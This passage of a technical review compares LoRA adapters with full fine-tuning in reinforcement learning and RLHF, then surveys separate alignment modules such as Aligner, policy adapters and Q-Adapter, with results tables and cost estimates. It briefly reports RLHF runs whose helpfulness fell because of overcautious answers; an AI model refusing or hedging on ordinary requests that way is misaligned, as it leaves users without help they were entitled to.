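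Thinking Machines improved on earlier comparisons mainly by searching for the best learning rate separately in every condition, with ranks from 1 to 512. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and rewarded correct answers. They avoided Qwen models in these runs because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves math performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise, even at rank 1. It also did well over a wider range of learning rates than full training did.

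A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 problems. At their best learning rates, full training and LoRA at several ranks improved the model at almost the same rate. Their scores on held-out problems from the AIME competition were similar, and both methods produced models that backtracked and checked their work.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A fit to supervised runs on 14 Llama and Qwen models put the ratio at 9.8. Thinking Machines has no adequate theory of why it should be ten. There is a partial explanation for a related finding, that the best rate hardly depends on the rank. LoRA's change to a matrix is

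$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

where $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^{\top}$ a row of $A$. This is $\alpha$ times an average of $r$ simple pieces. All the pieces start out with the same expected update, so averaging more of them doesn't change the expected size of the first step. Between rank 4 and rank 512, the best rate varied by less than a factor of two.

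The tenfold difference in learning rates makes much of the older evidence harder to interpret. Using full training's learning rate for LoRA, perhaps to keep the comparison fair, may leave the adapter barely trained. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although in supervised training of a safety classifier, not in RLHF. A first comparison, with 15 runs per method, was inconclusive. When the learning rate was selected separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full training 84.07%, making them equivalent within one percentage point.

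The same problem arises with learned rewards. *AERO* (2026) describes online RLHF in which a reward model supplied the preferences. A learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, suitable for full training of models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, produced little improvement when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama through LoRA. They settled on $2\times10^{-5}$, 40 times higher. Because the models differed in size, 40 isn't a reliable estimate of the ratio between LoRA and full-training rates, but the result shows that settings from full training can't simply be carried over.

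Thinking Machines also found that results depend on which layers receive adapters. Besides attention, each block of a language model contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's representation separately and holds most of the parameters. In supervised training, adapters in the attention layers alone did worse than adapters in the MLP layers alone, even with slightly more trainable parameters (250 million at rank 256, compared with 240 million at rank 128). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit. The same pattern held in reinforcement learning on MATH.

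Google's study put its adapters only in the attention layers, so its results may understate what LoRA can do. Lin and colleagues, however, needed adapters in the attention layers to make low ranks work in their alignment runs. Adapting all the large matrices avoids the choice between layers and adds few parameters at low rank.

### Counting the bits in a reward

Why would rank 1 be enough? Thinking Machines offers an argument from information theory. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, the update from one answer is $G=S\cdot A$. Here $S$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more probable, and $A$ (no longer LoRA's matrix) is the advantage, the amount by which the reward beat expectations. $S$ depends only on the policy and its answer. Anything the update reveals about the reward function $R$ must therefore come through the single number $A$,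 which gives the bound

$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\;\le\;H(A)\;\le\;\log_2 B$$

where $I$ is the information that the update carries about the reward function, $H$ is entropy, and $B$ is the number of values that $A$ can take. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the limit is about one bit per answer. Even that is generous. A result carries a full bit only when the policy is right half the time, and at a 10% success rate it carries about 0.47 bits.

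In the MATH experiment, the policy wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, which yields at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which neural networks stored about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the run's maximum. Supervised training provides about one bit per token, so even a small dataset of 6 million tokens would offer enough information to fill the adapter. This is consistent with LoRA falling short on the largest datasets that Biderman and colleagues tested.

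One bit per answer is too low a limit for RLHF, because a reward model gives graded scores. If the advantage could take 1,024 distinguishable values, each answer could carry up to 10 bits, and the same 320,000 answers could carry up to 3.2 million. With scores stored as 16-bit numbers, the ceiling would be 5.1 million bits. The comfortable margin then nearly disappears at rank 1, but a rank-8 adapter has eight times the capacity, so the conclusion still holds for the modest ranks that developers commonly use.

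PPO's value model doesn't change this estimate much. It spreads the final reward over individual tokens but adds no information about what people prefer. The KL penalty adds none either, because it only compares the policy with the reference model. Scoring each step of an answer separately could supply far more bits. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

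The human labels set a separate limit, because each comparison contributes at most one bit. The 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries therefore contain at most 92,000 bits about the labellers' preferences, however finely the reward model scores the summaries. The rest of the detail in its scores comes from its pretraining and its errors.

A more serious gap in the argument is that it relies on the amount of information needed to choose a behaviour, which may be much less than the change in weights needed to produce it. One bit is enough to specify that a model should answer in French instead of English. If the model can already write in both languages, a small change to its weights may be enough, but a model with no French in its training data would need a great deal of further training. The argument is therefore most convincing where pretraining has already supplied the ability and reinforcement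 learning only has to bring it out. Tone, caution and instruction-following probably belong in this category, but unfamiliar skills may not.

### Replications with verifiable rewards

The attempts to repeat the Thinking Machines result also used verifiable rewards, not human preferences. Hugging Face, which maintains the training library TRL, reproduced the finding on SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps of training on mathematics, a rank-1 adapter with a learning rate ten times higher matched the reward curve of full training. The comparison covers only reward during training. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also reports that adapters match full training when data is limited, with roughly the same tenfold difference in learning rate.

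*SRPO* (2026) describes a method that combines reflection on earlier attempts with distillation. Full training scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, and a rank-128 LoRA adapter reached 97.8% of that score. The gap is about 1.6 percentage points, or half a problem on a 30-problem test. The method is a fairly demanding test of LoRA because distillation gives a model much more to learn from than one score per answer does.

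The most systematic comparison of adapters is less favourable to them. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 17,400 mathematical problems, using full training and more than a dozen kinds of adapter. The model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. The table gives each study's accuracy in percent. The columns come from different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

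| Training | Yin and colleagues, 1.5B model | Kazakov and Javat, 8B model, first seed |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 79.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 77.3 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 84.0 |
| Full training | 44.9 | 77.3 |

Yin and colleagues' model scored 40.5 before any of this training, so their rank-1 adapter appears to have learned nothing useful. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. Kazakov and Javat found the opposite pattern, with rank 1 doing as well as any higher rank. (At rank 128 and above, their runs collapsed, which Thinking Machines did not see with the same base model.)

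The learning rate may account for part of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-5}$ for every method, and tried lower rates for LoRA but none higher. If the tenfold rule holds, no single rate could suit both LoRA and full training. Their overall scores also differ from the plain averages of the six test scores in the same table. By my arithmetic, those averages are 38.8 for full training and 36.6 for both rank-32 LoRA and the untrained model, which would mean that LoRA gained nothing overall at rank 32 either. Gains this small make it hard to judge the effect of rank. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm from DAPO to GRPO lowered LoRA's score to 40.5, as did reducing the rank to 1.

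The starting models may also matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could already lay out a long solution, so any improvement had to come from better reasoning. Kazakov and Javat's base model had to learn the expected answer format too, which is probably easier for a tiny adapter to learn than better reasoning. Neither study tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

DoRA came out ahead of both LoRA and full training in each column. It separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction:

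$$W'=m\,\frac{W+BA}{\lVert W+BA\rVert_c}$$

The denominator scales every column to length one, and $m$ then sets the lengths, so the adapter can turn a column without also stretching it. The evidence is too thin to support Yin and colleagues' advice that developers stop using plain LoRA for this kind of training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DoRA scored 55.0 and LoRA 54.8, with no fully trained model for comparison. DoRA lost nearly all of its lead over full training when Kazakov and Javat repeated their runs with three random seeds. It averaged 74.4 with a spread of 10.9 points, and full training averaged 73.2 with a spread of 7.6.

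Some adapters do fail badly. In tests by Yin and colleagues, PiSSA, which initialises the adapter from the strongest directions in the frozen matrix, scored 0.2. They think this initialisation forces changes into directions that reinforcement learning normally leaves alone. IA³, which only rescales signals inside the model, fell to 22.3, far below the untrained model. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) notes that researchers understand LoRA variants less well in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, so success in one is a poor guide to success in the other.

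Mathematics may also be an unusually easy case for LoRA. Kazakov and Javat trained the same Qwen3 model on logic puzzles and found a wider gap. Rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8% on held-out puzzles, while full training scored 19.1%. They ran each method only once, and the mathematics results varied enough between seeds that this gap could be partly luck. Still, it is what one would expect if low ranks are enough only for abilities that pretraining has largely supplied.

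### A graded reward that LoRA failed to use

*Judging the Judges* (2026) provides evidence against LoRA in a setting closer to RLHF. Language models scored each answer against a written rubric, so the reward was graded, though it didn't come from human comparisons. The researchers trained policies on three versions of this reward, both fully and through rank-32 adapters in all the attention and MLP layers, with the same compute budget. Full training scored 0.296 with the first judge, 0.317 with a different one and 0.330 with an ensemble of judges, while LoRA scored 0.295 with all three. LoRA's 95% confidence interval for the ensemble was 0.276 to 0.314, below full training's score.

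The researchers suggest that the adapter's capacity, rather than the quality of the reward, limited LoRA. That is hard to believe if capacity means how much information the adapter can store. A rank-32 adapter for Kazakov and Javat's 8-billion-parameter model has about 87 million parameters. At two bits per parameter and 16 bits per answer, filling it would take more than ten million answers. A learning rate that was too low for LoRA could also produce the same flat scores, because a policy that barely changes will score about the same whichever reward it trains on. LoRA's answers were also two to four times shorter on average, and short answers tend to miss points on a rubric.

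The result still counts against using adapters. If it holds more widely, a developer who pays for a better reward would benefit only with full training. Repeating the LoRA runs at several higher learning rates would show whether the adapter or its settings caused the result.

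## The case for leaving the model frozen and attaching a separate module

A company that rents its model through an API can't train a LoRA adapter inside it, and a company that replaces its model every few months would have to train a new adapter each time. A separate module could solve both problems. Switching the module off also restores the upstream model's original behaviour, which is useful to attackers as well as to the company.

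None of this matters much unless the module can do what RLHF does. In principle it can, and this follows from the RLHF objective.

### A correction that could sit outside the model

The exact solution to that objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a frozen model has only two possible replies to the panicking user, a blunt one with probability 0.6 and a warm one with probability 0.4. Their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The blunt reply keeps its weight of 0.6, since $e^0=1$. The warm reply's weight becomes $0.4\times e^2$, or about 2.96. Dividing both by their total of 3.56 gives the blunt reply a probability of about 0.17 and the warm one about 0.83.

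The change comes entirely from the two factors, 1 and 7.39, which a module outside the model could supply. They depend on the rewards and $\beta$ but not on the frozen model, so they would also work on a different one. A model that initially gave the warm reply a probability of only 0.1 would end at 0.45, the same probability that an ideal RLHF run on that model would produce.

A factor can only reweight answers that the upstream model might already give. If a good answer starts with a chance of one in a million, multiplying by 7.39 raises it to only about seven in a million. An ideal RLHF run with the same reward and KL penalty has the same limit, so this isn't a reason to prefer RLHF.

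The practical difficulty is applying a factor for whole answers one token at a time. The exact correction at each step is

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{V(x,y_{\le t})}{V(x,y_{<t})}$$

where $V$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer from that point. A module that knew $V$ would lose nothing by working token by token. Computing it would mean averaging over an astronomical number of continuations, though, so a real module has to estimate it.

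A cruder method treats the module as a second language model, multiplying the two models' next-token probabilities at every step and rescaling the result. In an invented example of how this can fail, an answer has two possible openings, each with two possible endings, and both models assign the two openings equal probability. After the first opening, both models give 90% to the same ending. After the second, the upstream model gives 90% to an ending that the module gives only 10%.

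Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers would favour the first opening by 82% to 18%, because the models agree about what follows it. Multiplying token by token gives each opening 50%, because neither model prefers one opening to the other. This method takes account of what follows the second opening only after the system has chosen it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, therefore treat the token-by-token product as an approximation to the whole-answer one.

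### Correcting finished answers

A module that runs only after the upstream model has finished its answer avoids this problem. The best-known example is *Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024), an ordinary language model that rewrites the upstream model's draft.

The Peking University researchers began with about 27,000 questions from public collections. Eight open models answered them, which produced 57,000 question-and-answer pairs after filtering. Annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The human annotators first wrote a harmless version and then made it more helpful. This produced 50,000 triples, each with a question, an original answer and a correction.

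Language models did most of the revising. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, Llama2-70B-Chat 7% and crowdworkers 27%. The rest were probably answers that the annotators left unchanged, since the researchers kept any answer that already met their principles.

Training has two steps. In the first, which Ji and colleagues call a warm-up, the module learns to copy. It receives a question and an answer, and its target is the same answer. In the second, the target is the correction. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, with the draft added to the prompt:

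$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\big]$$

Here $\mu_\phi$ is the module, $x$ the question, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the correction. Training uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. The combined system could reach a given correction from many different original answers, so its total probability of producing that correction is at least the probability of doing so through the one original answer in the training data. Reducing the module's loss therefore reduces an upper bound on the loss of the combined system.

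The copying step reflects the method's premise that editing is easier than answering. Many drafts need only a small change, and a module that can already copy only has to learn that change. Copy training improved the final module, although the researchers couldn't determine the best amount. They also found a direction in the module's internal activations that controlled how heavily it edited. Adding more of this direction moved the module steadily from copying towards rewriting.

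In one example, a parent had caught a daughter watching YouTube after forbidding it. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, advised taking away the tablet. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner acknowledged the parent's anger, then suggested an honest conversation and a way for the girl to earn back her privileges. In another example, a user was proud of a shelf built from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat replied with sensible congratulations. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner kept most of the reply but made it worse by adding a rambling final sentence.

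### Results on eleven upstream models

Ji and colleagues trained modules with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, then attached each to 11 upstream models without further training. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the original answers with the corrected ones. The percentages below are the corrected answers' wins minus their losses, divided by all comparisons, including ties.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter module. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each supply 700 prompts about harmful or sensitive subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

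| Upstream model | Helpful, BeaverTails | Helpful, HarmfulQA | Harmless, BeaverTails | Harmless, HarmfulQA | Reliable, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 16.3% | 25.8% | 28.0% | −1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.3% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 58.4% | 69.4% | 30.3% | 42.1% | 2.0% |
| Beaver-7B | 21.9% | 8.9% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 38.2% | 47.0% | 70.7% | 11.8% |
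| Vicuna-7B | 26.4% | 12.0% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 37.6% | 21.9% | 16.6% | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.0% | −1.0% | 55.9% | 33.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 19.9% | −5.7% | 7.4% | 22.1% | 1.5% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 20.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2% | −6.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.1% |

The paper reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% for this module in its abstract and conclusion, but 21.9% in its results section. The lower figure is the average of the two helpfulness columns above. The higher one matches the average of two other tests, one of empathy (82.5%) and one of reasoning about dialogues (55.2%). The lower figure is therefore the better guide to helpfulness, but it describes answers to risky prompts, not to everyday requests.

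Four of the 55 results in the table are negative. The module made GPT-4 slightly less reliable, and it made three models less helpful on HarmfulQA. With 700 prompts, chance alone can move a figure by up to about seven points, which may explain these losses and the small gains on Llama2-70B-Chat. The 13-billion-parameter module improved all three models' helpfulness on HarmfulQA, but GPT-4's reliability still fell by 0.2%.

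The module also helped upstream models it hadn't seen in training, but how much it helped depended on how much room for improvement they had. Six of the 11 upstream models had written drafts for its training data, and their helpfulness gain averaged 22.6%. The gain on the five unfamiliar models averaged 21.0%, but most of that came from Claude 2, whose answers were very short until the module more than tripled their average length. The other four gained only about 10%. All of these upstream models date from 2023, and current ones may have less room for improvement.

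GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections, so part of the gain may be distillation from a much stronger model into the small module. GPT-4 also served as a judge and could have favoured answers in its own style. This second concern is smaller, because a double-blind human evaluation of the 2-billion-parameter module on four upstream models gave results within four points of GPT-4's.

A further comparison suggests that the upstream model could supply some of the improvement itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner. Harmlessness rose by 15.3% with self-criticism and 26.9% with Aligner. On three weaker upstream models, Aligner improved helpfulness more than self-criticism did. A separate corrector is therefore most useful when the upstream model revises its own answers poorly,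 or when the owner wants standards that the model doesn't apply reliably.

### Aligner against RLHF

In the comparison that matters most here, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B separately with supervised training, RLHF and DPO, and compared each result with the original Alpaca-7B corrected by Aligner. They repeated this with three public preference datasets, training Aligner to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one. Positive figures favour Aligner.

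| Training data | Against RLHF: helpful | Against RLHF: harmless | Against DPO: helpful | Against DPO: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner's own corrections | 24.4% | 21.9% | 49.1% | 0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.7% | 8.8% | 33.3% | 27.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 9.6% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 30.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 25.5% | 13.1% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

On its own correction data, Aligner also beat supervised fine-tuning by 23.1% on helpfulness, but by only 0.4% on harmlessness. It never did worse than the other methods, but its lead over RLHF was much smaller on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic, than on the corrections that GPT-4 helped to write. We would expect this if much of Aligner's success comes from good corrections, because Aligner learns to write them, while RLHF learns only that they are better than the drafts.

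The RLHF baseline may also have been weak. In another experiment, the researchers used Aligner's corrections to fine-tune Alpaca-7B itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers raised helpfulness by 14.0%, while RLHF with the same answers marked as preferred lowered it by 38.9% and DPO lowered it by 51.3%. The researchers attribute the drops to overcautious answers. But InstructGPT shows that RLHF can make a model far more helpful, so a drop this large suggests unsuitable data or settings. The researchers list only one configuration for each method, and proving the module superior would require tuning the baselines properly.

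Model size also complicates the comparison, because two models produce each corrected answer. Another of the paper's tests compares systems of nearly the same total size. Llama2-7B-Chat with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner did better on the two sets of risky prompts than Llama2-13B-Chat, which Meta had aligned with RLHF. Llama2-7B-Chat had also been through RLHF, so this result supports adding a module after RLHF more than replacing RLHF with one.

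Ji and colleagues also tried using Aligner to improve RLHF. A preference dataset goes out of date as the policy changes, because the policy no longer writes the kinds of answers that people compared. Aligner can correct the policy's latest answers, and each original answer paired with its correction becomes a new comparison. Over three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved both safety and helpfulness, while ordinary repeated RLHF and DPO improved only helpfulness. This use is promising, but it retrains the model instead of leaving it frozen.

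### Reinforcement learning in an outside module

Aligner does without reinforcement learning. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, kept it and moved only the trainable parameters. Their "policy adapter" is a second language model outside the frozen one, which makes it a detached module in the terms used here. At each step, the system multiplies the two models' next-token probabilities:

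$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,p_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

The upstream model $p_\theta$ stays frozen. The combined system writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and reinforcement learning updates only the module $p_\phi$. Training rewards the finished answers of the same combined system that users will receive, so the module can learn to lower the probability of early tokens that tend to lead to bad answers. With enough capacity and training, it could represent the ideal factor $V$ exactly. The crude product in the earlier example failed because its module had not been trained for use in the combined system.

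To test toxicity reduction, the researchers used prompts that tend to provoke offensive continuations. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them and averaged it over prompts. The frozen GPT-2 large scored 0.527. Training its own weights reduced this to 0.218 with PPO and 0.196 with Quark, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Training an outside module instead reduced it to 0.125 with PPO and 0.138 with Quark. Fluency stayed close to that of the frozen model.

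This is a rare comparison in which the algorithm and reward stayed the same and the main difference was whether the trained parameters were inside or outside the model. The module performed better, but it was another GPT-2 large, so the combined system had twice as many parameters. The results for full training also came from earlier work, not new runs. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, provided both the reward and the evaluation scores. The experiment therefore shows that a module can optimise a given reward very well, but not that it learns human preferences, although Lu and colleagues report that human evaluation agreed with the automatic scores.

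GPT-3 was too expensive to run inside the training loop, so the module was trained alongside a smaller stand-in. A module trained with GPT-2 and then attached to GPT-3 reduced toxicity from 0.275 to 0.150. Using a stand-in trained to imitate GPT-3 reduced it further, to 0.101. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on non-toxic text cost far more and reduced toxicity only to 0.254. Even a module built on a distilled version of GPT-2, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's size, worked nearly as well as the main one.

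The method also helped with instructions that the upstream model had trouble following. When given a list of keywords to use in order, GPT-3 succeeded 37.0% of the time alone and 88.5% with the module, compared with 72.9% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 and 84.8% for GPT-4. A program could largely check success on this task, so it is closer to a verifiable reward than to a human preference. The researchers couldn't attach a module to GPT-4 because its token probabilities were not available.

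### Adding a new preference to an aligned model

IPA assumes that the developer has a reward function. *Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead covers the case where someone has downloaded a model already trained with RLHF and wants to add a new preference, say for harmlessness, without losing the old ones. The original reward $r_1$ is unknown because developers seldom publish it, and the new reward $r_2$ is only implicit in a set of comparisons. The goal is to maximise $r_1+r_2$.

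The frozen model's own probabilities can stand in for the missing reward. If RLHF worked perfectly, the frozen model $\pi_1$ is proportional to $e^{r_1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the objective favours and $r_1$ includes the original KL penalty. The ideal policy for both rewards is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{(r_1+r_2)/\alpha}\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r_2(x,y)/\alpha}$$

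This is the RLHF optimum again, with the already aligned model as the reference model. The unknown $r_1$ no longer appears, so the module needs to learn only the second factor.

Li and colleagues apply that factor token by token by training an adapter module to estimate a residual Q-function. For each possible next token, this function estimates how much the new preference will contribute to the rest of the answer, the same role as $V$ above. They show that it determines $r_2$ for a given frozen model, so they can fit it directly to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, without a separate reward model. They report that in experiments with Llama 3.1 on domain-specific preferences and HH-RLHF, the method learned new preferences while retaining existing knowledge.

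The derivation assumes that the frozen model is exactly optimal for its old reward, but no real model is. A real model's probabilities reflect flaws in its training as well as preferences, and the module inherits both. That may be acceptable to someone who already likes the model and only wants to adjust it.

### Propose, align and reduce

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) presents the Residual Alignment Model, partly as a reply to Aligner. The researchers object that Aligner can't start until the upstream model has finished, so users wait a long time for the first word, particularly when the answer is long. They also object that Aligner depends on drafts, which may differ from those in its training data. When it is trained on a preference dataset, the drafts are rejected answers, but in use the upstream model may write drafts that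 are already good.

Their module works on each token in three steps:

1. **Propose.** The upstream model draws several candidates for the next token.
2. **Align.** The module gives each candidate a weight based on its own probability for that token.
3. **Reduce.** The system rescales the weights to add up to one and draws a single token.

If the module gives three candidates probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, their chances of being chosen become 50%, 25% and 25%. The chosen token goes to the user and back to both models before the next one is chosen, so the first word appears almost at once.

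Training raises the module's probability of the target answers and lowers its probability of the upstream model's own answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\log Q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{upstream}}\big[\log Q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$Q_\theta$ is the module, and $a$ sets the strength of the second term. With preference data, the preferred answers are the targets and the rejected ones replace the upstream model's answers, so the upstream model doesn't need to run during training.

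The researchers' proof that multiplying token by token gives the same result as multiplying whole answers doesn't hold for language models. It swaps a sum over answers with a product over tokens, which is valid only if later probabilities don't depend on earlier tokens. In a language model they do, as in the example of the two openings. The training loss also doesn't teach the module to look ahead, whereas IPA's reinforcement learning can. Results barely changed when the researchers varied $a$ between 0.00001 and 0.1, even though the second term almost vanishes at the lower end. This suggests that the module is close to a small model fine-tuned on good answers.

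They tested it on HH-RLHF with a 1-billion-parameter module on Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter module on Qwen2.5 14B. They also trained Aligners of the same sizes. The table shows win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length.

| Upstream model | Measure | Alone | With Aligner | With the new module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | Helpfulness | 58.6% | 50.5% | 61.1% |
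| Llama, supervised | Harmlessness | 65.3% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama, DPO | Helpfulness | 68.0% | 55.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama, DPO | Harmlessness | 73.1% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen, supervised | Helpfulness | 61.5% | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen, supervised | Harmlessness | 61.0% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen, DPO | Helpfulness | 74.5% | 60.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen, DPO | Harmlessness | 71.4% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

The module improved all eight scores. With only 300 test examples, a single win rate could be off by about five points, but eight gains out of eight are unlikely to be luck. Still, adding the module to the supervised models produced only between a sixth and two-thirds of the improvement that full DPO did. The researchers didn't compare it with RLHF. On this evidence, a small module is a useful addition to preference training but only a partial substitute for it.

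The paper's headline figures are relative gains, which look larger than the absolute ones. On UltraChat, a set of general conversations, the reported 20.0% improvement amounts to about 1.3 percentage points on average, because the win rates were low. The researchers also fine-tuned the upstream models before attaching the module, using the preferred answers in the HH-RLHF experiment. They bypassed the module whenever its token probabilities differed from the upstream model's by more than a small amount. This protects the text from a weak module's errors, but it also means that the module has no effect where the two models differ most.

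Aligner did poorly here, although Ji and colleagues found that it beat RLHF on the same dataset. They used it to correct a weak upstream model, Alpaca-7B, whereas here a 1-billion-parameter corrector had to rewrite the output of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, a good model whose text it could hardly have produced itself. The training data may also matter. In Aligner's own triples, the correction is an edited version of the draft, but the two answers in a preference pair are usually separate attempts, so the module gets little practice in making small edits. A corrector probably needs real corrections to learn from and enough ability to reproduce a good draft without making it worse.

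A module that works on tokens must share the upstream model's vocabulary, the list of tokens into which that model divides text. This rules out many pairings, sometimes even between versions from one developer, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Closed models are harder to pair with a module, because their vocabularies may be unknown and there may be no small model from the same family to train.

### Adjustable strength

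Zhu and colleagues' method is a hybrid. They insert one new layer before the first layer of a frozen model and train only that layer with DPO. The new layer starts out passing its input through unchanged, as a LoRA adapter starts out adding nothing. By that description it is an adapter, and it needs access to the weights. What makes it relevant here is how they use it. For each token, the model computes one set of scores with the new layer and one without, then mixes them:

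$$\text{scores}=\lambda\,h_{\text{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{frozen}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the system behaves like the frozen model, and at $\lambda=1$ like the aligned one. Values above 1 push further in the same direction. Using a given $\lambda$ is roughly equivalent to training with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. In the example at the start of this section, the warm reply's probability would be 0.64 at $\lambda=0.5$, 0.83 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.97 at $\lambda=2$. Over longer answers the relation is only approximate, for the reasons given above.

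At $\lambda=1$, training the single layer was about as effective as full DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B with the new layer won 20.5% of comparisons, compared with 20.2% after full DPO and 3.1% for the supervised model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 25.7%, 25.2% and 5.4%. The table gives Qwen's results as Zhu and colleagues raised $\lambda$. The middle column is the score out of 10 for the second reply in a conversation, and the last is accuracy on school mathematics.

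| $\lambda$ | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Second reply, MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 7.01 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 14.2% | 7.53 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 25.7% | 6.70 | 72.7% |
| 1.5 | 30.7% | 5.94 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 5.58 | 65.5% |

Raising $\lambda$ improved single replies but lowered mathematics scores and, beyond $\lambda=0.5$, also worsened longer conversations. Full DPO scored 7.80 on the second reply, so the weakness in conversation seems to come from the added layer. Mathematics was compared only across values of $\lambda$, so it is unclear whether the layer or the preference data caused that loss. Llama was more robust. Its score rose from 57.0% to 60.7% at $\lambda=1$ and fell to 54.7% only at $\lambda=2$.

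These losses show that freezing the weights doesn't by itself prevent an alignment tax, because the combined system's answers can get worse even though every original weight is intact. But freezing the model does make the loss easy to undo. If Qwen's arithmetic suffers, its owner can lower $\lambda$ for mathematical questions, whereas a developer who trained all the weights would have to retrain the model or average it with an earlier version.

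## Which approach costs less to train and to run

Ji and colleagues make the strongest claim about efficiency. They report that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model takes 22.5 times the training resources with RLHF, and 11.25 times with DPO, as training Aligner, their 7-billion-parameter corrector. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratios are 2.25 for RLHF and 1.125 for DPO. By these figures, a separate module takes far fewer resources to train than either alternative, at least for large models. But the comparison leaves out adapters and doesn't count the resources needed to run the models after training.

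### Where the factor of 22.5 comes from

Ji and colleagues don't show how they calculated the figure. Their appendix lists training settings and hardware (eight Nvidia A800 GPUs) but no memory use or training hours. They state only that the four models in PPO have the same size and that the software splits the trained models across GPUs. In one passage they call the figure a ratio of training parameters, but that ratio would be 20, because RLHF trains the policy and the value model, a total of 140 billion parameters, compared with Aligner's 7 billion.

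Memory does give the right number. Biderman and colleagues set out what a training run has to store with Adam, the usual optimiser. Each trained parameter needs 4 bytes for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages, so 16 in all. A frozen parameter needs only its value, which fits in 2 bytes. PPO trains two models and freezes two, so full-weight RLHF at 70 billion parameters takes

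$$2\times 70\times 16+2\times 70\times 2=2{,}520\ \text{GB}$$

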